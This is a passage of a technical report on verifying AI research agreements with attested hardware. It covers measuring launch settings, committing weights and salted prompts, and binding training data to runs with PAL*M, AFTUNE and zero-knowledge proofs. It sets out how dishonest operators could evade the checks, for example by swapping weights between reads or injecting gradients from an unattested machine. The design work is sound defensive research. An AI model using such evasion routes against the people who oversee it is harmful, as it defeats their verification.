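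Strict validation, as in Meta's fix for environment variables, limits a setting's values without measuring them, so it suits settings that have to differ between machines. But Meta wrote its rules to keep out malicious code, and they would do little to enforce a research agreement. For example, `chat-model` and `research-model` both consist of letters and a dash, so a check on characters would accept either one. For a setting like this, the measured code should contain a short list of permitted values.

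| Remedy | What the verifier must check | What happens if the operator changes a setting |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration digest on the command line | Launch measurement, text of the file, and boot code that compares the digests | The boot check fails, or the launch measurement changes |
| Policy digest in the host-data field | Launch measurement, the field, and text of the policy | A different policy changes the field; the engine rejects a forbidden command, and the report stays the same |
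| File measurement log | Register, log entries, and the policy that selects files | The server starts, and an unexpected entry appears in the log |
| Strict validation | Launch measurement, validation code, and all values that it accepts | The machine rejects a bad value; an accepted value leaves no trace in the report |

### Launch flags that change the activity

If a measured image contains an inference server and a training launcher that both read their options from an unmeasured file, the substitution test shows which of those options an agreement must cover. The agreement can leave out the dozens of other options that most programs have, such as an inference server's port number or memory limit.

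| Setting | What a change could do | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Model path | Load a forbidden model | A fixed path and a digest of the weights |
| Adapter loading | Let a request add extra weights to an approved model | Off, or a list of approved adapter digests |
| Tool access | Give the model a shell or a network connection | A fixed list of tools |
| Logging | Stop the log, or send it where the verifier won't see it | On, with a fixed destination |
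| Remote code | Run program files that come with the model | Off |
| Training script | Run a different training program | A digest of the script and everything it imports |
| Number of machines and coordinator's address | Make the machine part of a much larger run | Fixed values, checked against the other machines |

The model path has the same weakness as the `latest` tag, because the operator can put different weights at the same path. The verifier therefore needs both the path and a digest of the weights.

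The remote-code option is the most dangerous inference setting. Some models come with their own program files, and a server with this option on will run them, so a folder that is supposed to contain only data can introduce new code. Weight files can also introduce code, depending on their format. WhatsApp's servers originally loaded weights from Python's pickle format, which can contain programs that run when the file loads. Meta switched to vLLM, and the code that loaded those files no longer runs in production.

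A training launcher is a small program that starts a training script on one or more machines. The script's name is one of its arguments, so measuring the launcher alone reveals almost nothing about what it will train. The number of machines matters because of the draft treaty's compute thresholds. A machine that performed 5×10²¹ FLOP may have completed a small run that needs no permission, or it may have been one of 400 machines in a banned run of 2×10²⁴ FLOP. If the launcher's options were unmeasured, the machine's report would look the same in both cases.

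Measuring the configuration file isn't enough if the operator can override it from somewhere else. In many programs, command-line arguments override environment variables, which override the file, and defaults fill in anything missing. Measured start-up code can prevent such overrides by clearing the environment and building the whole command from the measured file, with every relevant option written out. The server could also hash its final settings and extend a runtime register with the hash before it accepts any requests. A few settings may be simpler to build into the program itself. Tinfoil's router, which directs each request to a machine running the right model, has a built-in list that ties each model to the source of its expected measurements. Changing that list requires a new release with a new measurement.

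Some servers also let an administrator load adapters or change the logging level while the server is running. The measured code should disable those commands or record each use. Otherwise, the start-up settings could be out of date within minutes.

### Launch state and running state

A measured image may contain a safeguard that never runs. Gloria Z makes this point about programs in general. The WhatsApp review found an example, in which the image's program for checking models and prompts against a public log could fail silently. Meta made the main server depend on the check, and tests confirmed that the server no longer starts if the check fails.

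An image can also contain a program that shouldn't run but could. zkSecurity found two in dstack's production image, a login program and an agent that lets the host run commands and read files inside the virtual machine. The login program's service wasn't running, and the agent would have started only if the host had attached a particular virtual device. Attaching the device at launch would have changed the measurements, and attaching it later failed only because the virtual machine had no suitable slot. The auditors warned that a small change to the configuration could add one. The developers removed the agent from the image. An image used under a research agreement should likewise leave out any shell, package manager or remote-access tool that the permitted work doesn't need.

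Asking for a new report doesn't solve this problem. The signature would be new, but the launch measurement may be months old, and the runtime registers may not have changed since start-up. Gloria Z notes that a compromised kernel could replace programs or alter configuration files after boot. Tinfoil makes such changes harder by mounting its image and model disks read-only, but a compromised kernel could still change programs in memory.

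Start-up code can provide some evidence that a safeguard ran by extending a register after the safeguard succeeds. dstack records a series of events this way, including the digest of its main configuration file, and then adds a marker that the boot measurements are complete. Applications can later add their own events to the same register, so a verifier looking for proof of a start-up check should accept only an entry before the marker, as an application could have forged any later one.

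An entry shows that the machine reached a certain step, but a logger that started correctly could still crash a minute later. The server should stop accepting requests whenever the logger stops. A verifier can test this by starting the same image with a wrong configuration file, starting it without the log container, and killing the logger while the server is working. If the server still answers requests in any of these tests, its attestation can't support a claim that it logs everything. Trail of Bits believes this kind of testing, with deliberately faulty components and malicious inputs, could have caught many of the WhatsApp issues.

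## Committing model weights and standing prompts

A server with fixed start-up settings still loads whatever weights it finds at the model path. Those weights and the system prompt determine most of what the server can do. Both suit hashing because they change much less often than users' requests.

### Hash, bind, then serve

The basic procedure takes place entirely inside the CVM:

1. The measured server reads the weight files into protected memory.
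2. It computes a digest of that copy.
3. It binds the digest to the attestation evidence, using the report data or a runtime register.
4. It loads the model from the same copy and starts accepting requests.

The report data field has only 64 bytes and must also cover the nonce and the connection key, so the server hashes everything together:

`report data = H(nonce || connection key || weight digest || prompt digest)`

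The verifier receives the separate values alongside the report and recomputes the hash. WhatsApp's private AI service works roughly this way. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last revised October 2026), a program in the CVM collects the evidence about models, prompts and containers into a bundle. It then puts a digest of the bundle into the report data, next to a digest of the key.

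On an Intel machine, the server can extend a runtime register with the digest instead of putting it in the report data, which is somewhat safer. Software fills in the report data anew for each report, so an attacker who later took over the server could write any digest there. With the register, the attacker could still load another model without recording it, but couldn't erase the first model's entry.

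With either method, the digest is only as trustworthy as the measured server code that writes it. If an operator edits the code to report an approved model's digest while loading another model, the launch measurement changes. But if the code is secret, the verifier can't rule out that the original code already does this.

### Reading the file twice

The server has to hash and load the same copy of the weights because the host controls the disk. Suppose the server hashes the model file, closes it, and reopens it to load the weights. The host can supply model A for the first read and model B for the second. The report then contains A's digest and a valid signature, while the server answers requests with B.

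Spoczynski and Melara (2025) warn in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that an attacker could change a model after the CPU has checked it and before the GPU runs it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The paper's sample loader has a similar gap because it reads the file to hash it, then passes the same path to PyTorch's loading function, which opens the file again. Linux may serve the second read from a copy it has kept in protected memory, but this isn't guaranteed, especially when the model nearly fills that memory.

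Tinfoil (2026) instead checks the weights on every read with a tool called Modelwrap, which uses the same kernel feature that protects a root file system. Modelwrap splits the model's files into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one, then hashes the digests in groups of 128, repeating until one root digest remains. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks and needs four rounds of grouping, so the kernel can check any block with about five hashes. If a block doesn't match, the kernel returns a read error and the inference server never receives the data.

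The root digest is in the configuration file whose digest is on the kernel command line, so the launch measurement depends on the weights before any of them load. In the basic procedure the server reports what it found on the disk, whereas a Tinfoil machine can read only what its operator declared in advance. vLLM needs no changes. In Tinfoil's tests, the extra digests made the files about 0.8% larger, and loading a model from a fast drive took about 80% longer. The checks cause no slowdown once the weights are in GPU memory.

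### What to record besides the weights

Two servers with identical weights can behave quite differently. The table lists what else an operator can change.

| Item | What could change while the weight digest stays the same | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | Extra weights that alter the model's skills | Each adapter's digest, paired with the digest of its base model |
| Tokenizer | How text turns into the units that the model reads | A digest of all the tokenizer's files |
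| Chat template | How the server lays out a conversation for the model; some templates add instructions of their own | A digest of the template in use, including one set by a launch option |
| System prompt | The task the model performs | A commitment that includes a secret random value |
| Sampling defaults | How random the answers are, and how long the model may write or reason | The final values, and whether a request can override them |
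| Quantization | Rounding the weights to fewer bits to save memory | A digest of the rounded files, or the rounding method and its settings |

An adapter's digest isn't enough by itself, because the same adapter can have different effects on different base models. Spoczynski and Melara therefore want the evidence to link the adapter to its base model.

The system prompt may matter most for a research agreement. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes an application in which several parties submit private lists to an attested model. The system prompt specifies what the model should look for across the lists, such as classes of drug that all the parties prescribe. With a different system prompt, the same code and weights would perform a different task.

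An operator can put all these items under one digest or give each its own. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalog using OpenSSF Model Signing, a format that lists a hash for every file in one manifest and signs the manifest as a whole. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a system for attesting what a training or inference program did, instead records separate digests for the model, the tokenizer, any adapter and the settings. Separate digests seem better for an agreement, because the verifier can see that the weights have stayed the same even if the operator rewrites its system prompt every week.

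### File order and conversion

A large model usually comes in dozens of files, and the digest of the files joined end to end depends on their order. Different file systems may list the same folder in different orders, so an honest operator and verifier could get different digests for the same model.

If the server hashes each file, sorts the digests and hashes the sorted list, the result no longer depends on file order, but it also doesn't cover the file names. An operator with two adapters in files called `default` and `research` can then swap their contents without changing the digest, and every ordinary request will use the research adapter. Joining files without recording their lengths loses the boundaries between them, since `AB` followed by `C` gives the same string as `A` followed by `BC`. A sound manifest has one line per file, sorted by path, with the file's path, length and digest.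 The model's digest is then the digest of the manifest.

The verifier also has to know every hashing parameter. The documentation for Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) explains that the tool sets the hash algorithm and block size explicitly, so a new default in some library can't alter the result. It also fixes the versions of the programs that build the file system. The machine that later checks the weights doesn't read the hashing parameters from the disk, since the host could have changed them there.

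A digest can also describe the wrong version of a model. Operators often convert a model before they use it, for example by merging an adapter into it or rounding its weights to 4 bits. If the server hashes the original files but runs the converted ones, the digest identifies the original model and not the one that is running. The server should hash the files it loads.

The verifier may then have a reference value for the original model but none for the converted one. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this by attesting the conversion as well. A measured program records the digests of the original model, the conversion method, the settings and the result, so the verifier can trace the running model back to the original. Some servers round the weights while loading them and never write a converted file. For these, the original's digest is enough if the rounding code is part of the measured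 image and the evidence includes its settings.

### How long hashing takes

Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about 28 seconds in most runs to hash Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model, with SHA-256. Hashing time grows in proportion to size, so a 1 TB model would take

`28 s × 1,000 GB / 15 GB ≈ 1,870 s`

or about 31 minutes. This is an extrapolation, and it assumes that the processor hashes at the same speed throughout and that storage keeps up. One test took only 10 seconds for the same model, which would scale to 11 minutes. Other figures suggest that half an hour is about right for planning. Spoczynski and Melara expect CPU hashing to exceed "tens of minutes" for models approaching 1 TB. Tinfoil packaged a 554 GB model in 13 minutes and 25 seconds, including the time to write the disk image, which works out at 24 minutes per terabyte.

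A half-hour delay matters little for a server that then runs for weeks, but it's a serious problem for an operator that starts and stops servers as demand changes. Ordinary SHA-256 must process a file from beginning to end. With a hash tree like Tinfoil's, processor cores can hash different blocks at the same time, so 16 cores at the speed above would finish 1 TB in about two minutes if the storage could deliver 8.6 GB per second. Spoczynski and Melara propose moving the hashing to the GPU, which has at least ten times the CPU's memory bandwidth. The GPU can already do the hashing, but they expect hardware attestation of the result only with TDX Connect, which extends Intel's protected machines to GPUs.

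### Models that change while the server runs

Many servers can load an adapter or replace the whole model without restarting. During reinforcement learning, they may do this every few minutes, as the training program sends updated weights to the machines that generate attempts. A digest computed at start-up then no longer matches the model that is running.

To keep the record accurate, the server must hash each replacement before using it and extend a register with the digest. It should also record when it unloads a model or adapter. Hashing a 100 MB adapter takes about a fifth of a second at the speed above. The verifier can use the event log to list every model and adapter the server loaded, in order, but not to tell which of them answered a particular request. To make that possible, the server has to include the model's digest in each entry of its request log.

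A client usually checks the attestation report once, when it connects. If the server changes models an hour later, the client still has a report with the old digest. The server should therefore close all open connections when it changes models, or send a new report over each one.

It's simpler not to allow swaps. Meta does this with its application containers. The CVM loads a container once, at boot, and must be reset to load a different version. Tinfoil's machines work the same way for weights, since the root digest is part of the launch measurement. Operators that serve a few approved models could probably accept this rule. It wouldn't work for reinforcement learning, because restarting and rehashing a large model could take longer than the training step that changed it.

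### Meta's artifact log

A weight digest in a report is of little use without something to compare it with. For WhatsApp's private AI service, Meta addresses this with a public, append-only log. Whenever Meta releases a new model, prompt or program for the service, it sends the digest to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare adds the digest to the log and returns a timestamped signature, which Meta calls a transparency proof.

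As of October 2026, the log had 12 sections, or namespaces. Language models, system prompts, containers and CVM base images each had their own, as did smaller items such as a list of trending topics. This separation stops Meta from passing off one kind of artifact as another and lets researchers see which part of the system has changed.

When a CVM starts, the host gives it the artifacts and their proofs. Measured software in the CVM hashes each artifact and loads it only if the proof is valid. The proofs then go into the bundle whose digest is in the report data. A user's phone connects to a CVM called the orchestrator. The models run in other CVMs, and the orchestrator checks their reports before it passes on a request. The phone relies on the orchestrator's measured code to check the language model, so anyone auditing the system needs to read that code too.

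Model proofs expire after some months and base image proofs after some weeks, to match how often Meta expects to update each. Meta can also withdraw an artifact early by adding it to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours with a signature valid for 24 hours. The list reaches the CVM through the host, so a dishonest operator could withhold new lists and keep using a revoked model, but only for about a day. The operator couldn't extend this period by turning back the CVM's clock, because the CVM gets its time from an authenticated time service and the hypervisor can't influence the counter that advances the clock.

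Meta releases the logged binaries to eligible researchers but keeps the models and system prompts private, so outsiders can learn that a running model is in the log and when it was added, but not what it can do. The log still prevents Meta from secretly giving one person a special model that leaks messages, because Meta would have to log that model first, and anyone could question the extra entry.

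The timestamps could be more useful under a research agreement than they are to WhatsApp's users. Nobody can log the digest of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a model logged nine months ago finished training at least nine months ago. A verifier would need to know this under the proposed rule that only older models may automate AI research, and the operator can prove it without revealing any weights. Meta's entries have expiry dates, so an agreement would have to let operators renew an entry while keeping its original date. The evidence would also have to show that no new adapters had been added to the old model.

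A verifier would need a stronger log, however. Meta acknowledges that Cloudflare keeps a simple log without a Merkle tree, the kind of hash tree that Tinfoil uses for weights. A tree would let anyone check mathematically that a new version of the log contains everything in the old one. For now, people have to trust Cloudflare not to remove or backdate entries, or keep their own copies. The parties to an agreement could ask for a tree or run the log jointly.

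### Services that publish digests

Outsiders can check much more when the weights are public. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* says the company keeps a public repository for each model it serves, with the root digest of the model's weights. Anyone can download the same version of the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, run Modelwrap on it and compare the result with the attested digest. A match shows exactly which model is running, and anyone can then test it on their own computer.

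Tinfoil's customers can also run private models. The root digest still appears in the evidence, so users can tell that they are getting the same model each time, but not which model it is. They are in much the same position as WhatsApp's users.

In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all binaries for its private AI service, which now also runs on Google's servers, but makes no separate promise about digests of model weights. Google and Anthropic keep their server software private, so outsiders can't check how it would compute a digest.

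The companies most affected by a research agreement would seldom publish weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may even want to keep its weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, where the owner can't directly access them. To open a commitment to such weights, the verifier would have to arrange for approved software to examine the model inside a CVM instead of asking for the files.

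### Refusing weights that aren't on a list

A verifier can use a model digest in an attestation report to detect a forbidden model after it has run. A server can prevent such a model from running by checking its digest against a built-in list of approved ones. If the launch measurement covers both the server's code and this list, the measurement alone supports the claim that the server ran only approved models.

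The list has to contain the digests themselves. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*, the list in Tinfoil's router instead assigns each model a repository, and the router gets the expected measurement from that repository's latest release. Tinfoil can therefore release different weights under the same name without changing the router's measurement, and a verifier who has read only the router's code has approved those weights in advance. The change would appear in a public log, which may satisfy customers who want to know when the weights change.

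With a built-in list, every newly approved model changes the server's code hash. The operator has to rebuild the image and restart its servers, and the verifier needs a new reference value. The verifier can confirm within minutes that only one line of the list has changed if the source is public and the build is reproducible, but private code may need another review for each new model. The work also grows with the number of models. Spoczynski and Melara describe companies with thousands of fine-tuned variants, each of which needs its own digest.

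A server could avoid this by carrying the verifier's public key instead of a list. It would then accept any weights whose digest the verifier had signed, and its code hash would stay the same as new approvals arrived. Meta's machines already work much like this, except that the signature comes from Cloudflare, which logs whatever Meta submits without judging it. If the verifier signed instead, the same mechanism would restrict which models can run. It would also need Meta's expiry dates and revocation list, because otherwise an approval the verifier regretted would stay valid indefinitely.

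For an agreement with only a few approved models, the built-in list is probably worth the trouble, since it leaves no approvals to expire or revoke. A company that updates its models every week would need signed approvals. In both cases, the server should include the weight digest in its evidence unless the operator has a strong reason to hide it, so that a verifier who later finds a mistake in the list can tell which machines ran the affected model. The verifier also has to decide which digests to approve, and a later section covers ways to examine private weights.

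### A short prompt needs a secret random value

Committing a system prompt takes more care than committing weights. Imamura notes that a digest hides its contents only if there are too many possibilities for someone to find the right one by trial and error. A new model's weights easily meet that condition, but a short prompt may not.

Suppose an operator publishes the plain digest of a two-sentence system prompt. A competitor who knows the company's usual wording can list 1,000 plausible versions, with different product names and a few optional rules. The competitor hashes all 1,000, which takes a laptop about a millisecond, and compares the results with the published digest. If the real prompt is on the list, the match identifies it.

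The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random value, called a salt:

`commitment = H(salt || prompt)`

With a salt of 32 random bytes, the competitor would have to try each of the 1,000 prompts with each of 2²⁵⁶ possible salts, which is infeasible. To open the commitment later, the operator gives the verifier the salt and the prompt, and the verifier recomputes the hash. The operator can't substitute a more innocent prompt, because that would require finding a second salt and prompt with the same digest. The salt should have a fixed length so that nobody can move the boundary between it and the prompt.

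The measured server also needs the salt to check that the prompt it loads matches the commitment. The operator should use one salt for each version of a prompt and share it among all the servers running that version. If each server had its own salt, the verifier couldn't tell whether two servers were running the same prompt. An operator that loses the salt can't open the commitment, so an agreement should treat a lost salt like any other lost record.

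Putting the prompt's plain digest inside a larger manifest doesn't hide the prompt. If the other files belong to a public model, the competitor can build the manifest 1,000 times, once with each candidate prompt, and compare the final digests. The salt must also be secret. Modelwrap salts its hash tree but derives the salt from the model's public name so that anyone can rebuild the tree.

An operator needs to salt the hash of its model weights only if it wants to hide that it is using a model others already have. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can hash it and recognize an unsalted digest, which helps a verifier who wants to know which models are running.

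## Binding training data, settings and results to one run

A weight digest identifies a model but doesn't show where it came from. To check that no prohibited training took place, a verifier needs evidence about the run that produced the weights, including its data and settings.

Training is harder to cover than serving. A training framework has the same code hash whether it runs a permitted fine-tune of a small model for an afternoon or a training run that the agreement bans for two months. The data is also too large to measure at launch. The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, takes up over 800 GB, far more than the memory of a typical CVM. It has to stay on the host's disk while the training program reads it in random order, a few records at a time. The host can alter any record until the program reads it.

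PAL\*M, the system from January 2026 that also attests model conversions, deals with both problems.

### From a request to a signed report

In the protocol that Chantasantitam and colleagues describe, an *initiator* requests an operation and later hands the evidence to the verifier. The initiator could be a customer, an auditor or one of the operator's own researchers. The verifier doesn't have to be online during the operation, which helps when a run lasts for weeks. The steps are:

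1. The initiator sends the operator the name of the operation, a challenge, and the inputs or the addresses of repositories that hold them.
2. The host saves the inputs to its disk, where it can still tamper with them.
3. A CVM reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes what it reads. Its launch measurement covers the training code and the scripts that do the hashing.
4. The CVM runs the operation on an attached GPU, hashes the outputs, and obtains a token in which the GPU attests to its own firmware and configuration.
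5. The CVM fills in the report data, and the quoting enclave signs the report.
6. The initiator passes the signed report to the verifier, along with the outputs if they aren't secret.

The report data ties the request to the result:

`operation || challenge || input digests || output digests`

Only a hash of this string fits in the field, as with the weight digest. The operator can't later claim a different dataset for the run or attach the report to a different model.

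The challenge shows how old the report is. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest using a timestamp for most operations, since the verifier isn't there to send a nonce. For inference, they suggest the verifier publish expiring nonces, because an operator could otherwise run the same prompt many times and attest only the answer it liked. Under a research agreement, the initiator may work for the suspect and could write any date into the challenge, so the verifier should publish the challenges for training runs too.

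### What a report on a run asserts

PAL\*M defines each operation by its inputs, its output and the relation between them. The definition of training is:

`model = Train(dataset, configuration, architecture, tokenizer)`

The configuration holds the hyperparameters. The report contains a digest of each of the four inputs and of the trained model, together with the GPU's token.

Fine-tuning falls under a broader definition that also covers quantization and pruning, which removes some of a model's weights:

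`new model = Opt(old model, tokenizer, configuration, [adapter, dataset])`

The inputs in square brackets are optional. `Opt` is one of a fixed set of methods in the measured code, and the report includes a digest of the chosen method's identifier. For evaluation, the definition is:

`score = Eval(model, tokenizer, test set)`

The draft treaty would limit mid-sized training runs to a whitelist of techniques, which could help a verifier. If the measured image contained only those techniques, an operator could not add another without changing the launch measurement.

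`Train` means whatever the measured code does, so a verifier learns from the definition only as much as they understand of that code. PAL\*M builds on *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system by some of the same researchers. *Laminator* notes that attestation can confirm that a program used a privacy-protecting training method, but not that the program implemented it correctly.

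### Hashing records in any order

If a dataset fits in protected memory, the CVM loads it, hashes it once and trains on that copy. If the dataset stays on disk, the CVM has to hash each record when reading it. A running digest like the one in a runtime register wouldn't work well here, because each random order of the same records would produce a different value and the verifier would have nothing to compare it with.

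PAL\*M uses a *multiset hash* instead. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats count. For a multiset M, the hash is

`MSH(M) = product of h(b)^(count of b)`

over all the different records b. Here h turns a record into a number, and the multiplication takes place in a finite field. In PAL\*M this means that the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number of 2,048 bits.

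As a toy example, take the prime 101 and a dataset of three records whose hashes are 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by 101. Reading the records in the order 11, 5, 7 gives 55 and then 385, so the remainder is still 82. If the program reads the first record twice, the product is 5 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 1,925, and the remainder is 6. The CVM needs to store only one number, however large the dataset is.

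With a prime as small as 101, a cheat could easily find other records that also give 82. With a 2,048-bit prime, the hash's security depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

In the scheme described so far, a dishonest host can control the training order. It can return record 2 when the program asks for record 1, and later return record 1 when the program asks for record 2. The product stays the same because the program still reads every record once. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record together with the index that the program requested. If the host swaps the two records, the CVM hashes the text of record 2 with the number 1. That combination doesn't occur in the honest dataset, so the final value changes.

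The index doesn't fix the order of the program's requests. A number called the seed determines that order by controlling a random shuffle, and every shuffle gives the same multiset hash. Two runs can therefore have identical dataset digests and end with different weights. If the order matters to the verifier, the seed has to be in the configuration, which PAL\*M hashes in the ordinary way. The order matters if the verifier may want to repeat part of the run and get the same weights, and Chantasantitam and colleagues note that it can also affect properties of a model such as fairness. They checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, which searches a formal model for attacks, and it found none. In that formal model, the training program requests records in numerical order, so the result doesn't cover the choice of seed.

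PAL\*M also requires the program to read every record exactly once. Two full passes over the toy dataset would give 82² = 6,724, which leaves a remainder of 58 when divided by 101. A verifier who knew there had been two passes could square the reference value and get the same result. But a run that stops partway through the data has no reference value. For partial reads, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a hash tree, like the one Tinfoil uses for weights. A tree shows that each record the program read was genuine, but the verifier would have to use the seed and the number of steps to work out which records those were.

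### Linking reports into a chain

Each report covers one operation. A verifier can connect two reports when the output digest of one equals an input digest of the other. The table follows a model from its raw data to a single answer, using letters for digests.

| Report | Input digests | Output digests |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Raw dataset: a | Preprocessed dataset: b |
| Binding | Preprocessed dataset: b | Plain digest b and multiset hash m of the same data |
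| Training | Multiset hash of dataset: m; configuration: c | Model: d |
| Fine-tuning | Model: d; new dataset: e | Fine-tuned model: f |
| Evaluation | Model: f; test set: g | Score: s |
| Inference | Model: f; question: q | Answer: r |

The verifier can trace an answer to the report on the fine-tuned model f, then to the original model d, and then to the raw dataset. If the dataset's publisher has certified digest a, the verifier can connect the answer to a known dataset without seeing the data, weights or settings.

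Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* illustrates two gaps that the preprocessing and binding reports close. Training programs seldom read raw text. A separate program first converts it to tokens and cuts it into equal lengths, so the digest of the published dataset doesn't match anything in the training report. Publishers also normally release plain digests, and nobody can calculate a multiset hash from a plain digest without the data. A measured program therefore computes the digest and the hash from the same copy of the data and attests the pair.

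A chain accounts only for the model at its end. An operator could have trained 50 other models on the same data and thrown them away, and the chain would look the same. This is a serious gap for a research agreement, because most experiments produce models that nobody deploys. Closing it requires evidence that accounts for all of the machines' computing time, which a later section covers.

### What the measuring costs

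Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M in a TDX virtual machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and one H100 GPU. They trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on the BookCorpus collection of books and fine-tuned three newer models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares running times in the same protected machine with and without PAL\*M's measurements, averaged over five runs.

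| Operation | Where the data was | Without measurement | With measurement | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | Memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.014% |
| Training GPT-2 | Disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | Disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | Disk | 361.82 min | 369.56 min | 2.09% |
| Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini | Disk | 168.16 min | 170.48 min | 2.27% |
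| Preprocessing 1% of BookCorpus | Disk | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.64% |
| Computing statistics on BookCorpus | Disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.50% |

These overheads are shares of the total running time, which makes the larger ones look smaller than they are. Preprocessing took 60% longer than it would have without measurement, and computing statistics took 74% longer. (The times for Phi-4-Mini imply an overhead of about 1.4%, so the reported maximum of 2.27% for fine-tuning may be slightly too high.)

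Adding a record to the multiset hash takes about 2.4 milliseconds, whatever the program then does with the record, so it adds proportionally less to slower operations. Preprocessing a record takes only about 4 milliseconds, so the hash adds more than half to that time. Training GPT-2 on a record takes 43 milliseconds, and fine-tuning the larger models takes 197 to 376. An operator needs to preprocess a dataset only once, however many models are trained on it. A version of the hash based on elliptic curves cut the measuring time by 47%, but its speed depends on the data, which could leak information about private records.

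At the speed measured for GPT-2, hashing a trillion tokens in records of 1,024 tokens would take one processor core about 660 hours, or 32 cores about 21 hours. Training a large model on that much text takes much more computation, so hashing is unlikely to stop PAL\*M from working on bigger runs.

Attesting single answers adds more overhead. Measurement and attestation took 66% of the time for one answer from Llama-3.1-8B, mostly because the CVM had to hash the model first. They took 11% of the time for a session of 50 questions.

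### Runs on many machines

The bigger obstacle is that large training runs use thousands of GPUs, while the tests used one. PAL\*M also assumes that the model's weights fit in that single GPU's memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attested distributed training to future work.

The multiset hash itself extends easily to many machines. If one machine reads the toy records with hashes 5 and 7, and another reads the record with hash 11, their values are 35 and 11. Multiplying these gives 385, which leaves a remainder of 82, the same result as if one machine had read all three records.

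The machines in a distributed run exchange gradients, the numbers used to update the model's weights, and each machine combines its own gradients with those it receives. Suppose 99 machines attest that they trained on permitted data, but a hundredth machine outside the record sends them gradients from prohibited data. All 99 data digests would be correct, yet the model would still have learned from the prohibited data. To prevent this, the measured training program would have to check the attestation of every machine that sends it gradients and reject gradients from any machine that fails the check.

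### Laminator and Atlas

Laminator, PAL\*M's predecessor, uses the same kind of digests but runs in one of Intel's older single-application TEEs, without a GPU. Its largest model had 14.7 million parameters. Duddu and colleagues measured a training overhead of 0.32% in an 11-second run and 0.01% or less in the longer runs. The training itself was slow, taking about two and a half days for a text classifier with two million parameters. Laminator's verifier keeps a list of the properties each measured program may assert and rejects any others. PAL\*M's verifiers would need such a list too, because a program that correctly computes test scores should not be able to attest to training data.

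*Atlas*, by the Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), proposes keeping a record of every step from data collection to deployment, including an authenticated record of each transformation of a model. A verifier could then detect steps that were skipped or done in the wrong order. The evidence goes to a transparency service, which everyone has to trust. The researchers tried the design on two fine-tuning jobs. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, Atlas leaves the GPU's work outside the attested system and hashes whole files, so a host could change data that a program samples later. For an agreement, Atlas's records would be most useful for checking that required steps took place, such as a review of the training data before the run.

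### Hash now, recompute later

All these systems try to protect or record the computation as it happens. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which instead lets the operator train on ordinary, unprotected GPUs and checks samples of the work afterwards.

AFTUNE divides a run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. The training program hashes the numbers that pass between blocks and the weights at the start and end of each block, then sends the digests to the client. The operator keeps the numbers themselves. After training, the client picks some blocks at random. A CPU-based TEE on the operator's premises loads each chosen block, checks the stored numbers against the digests, recomputes the block and compares the results. The results need to agree only within a small tolerance, because different chips round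 numbers slightly differently.

AFTUNE does not require the whole model to fit inside protected hardware, so it could cover chips that have no confidential mode. Jin and colleagues found that it made training 18–36% slower for an 8-billion-parameter model and 11–28% for a 14-billion-parameter one. It also has to store between 131 and 304 GB of data for every 2,048 training samples. At the lower rate, a run on a million samples would need about 64 TB.

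The chance of catching cheating depends on how many of the run's blocks it affects. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and the client checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one is about `1 − 0.9¹⁰`, or 65%. Skipping half of the training steps affects so many blocks that checking 5% of them catches it 99.3% of the time. Altering a tenth of the weights at one step may affect only one block, so a client that checks half of all blocks has a 50% chance of catching it.

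Secretly replacing training data is the violation most like breaking a research ban. In one configuration, if an operator replaces 10% of the samples, checking 20% of all blocks detects it only 36% of the time. Checking 10% of the blocks that read the input raises this to 98%, because replaced data has to enter through those blocks. The client should keep its choice of blocks secret until training has finished, since an operator who can predict it could cheat in the blocks that won't be checked.

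Jin and colleagues considered a customer who supplies the data and settings and wants to check whether a cloud provider followed them. Under a research agreement, the operator would choose both and would have to commit to them before the run. Recomputing blocks would then show whether the declared run produced the declared model. A treaty body could also re-run whole declared workloads, as a later section explains.

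### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, and anyone can check it without seeing the private inputs. It doesn't depend on a secret inside a chip, so an operator who opens a server and extracts its keys gains nothing. This makes it very attractive for an agreement between states that distrust each other's chipmakers.

The drawback is that the proofs take a long time to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures from earlier systems, including Kaizen, which needs 882 seconds to prove a single training iteration of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 iterations one after another would take 102 days, for a model less than a tenth the size of GPT-2. Proofs for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only an adapter, exist for larger models. *Zero knowledge verification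 for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites a system that takes about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-parameter model.

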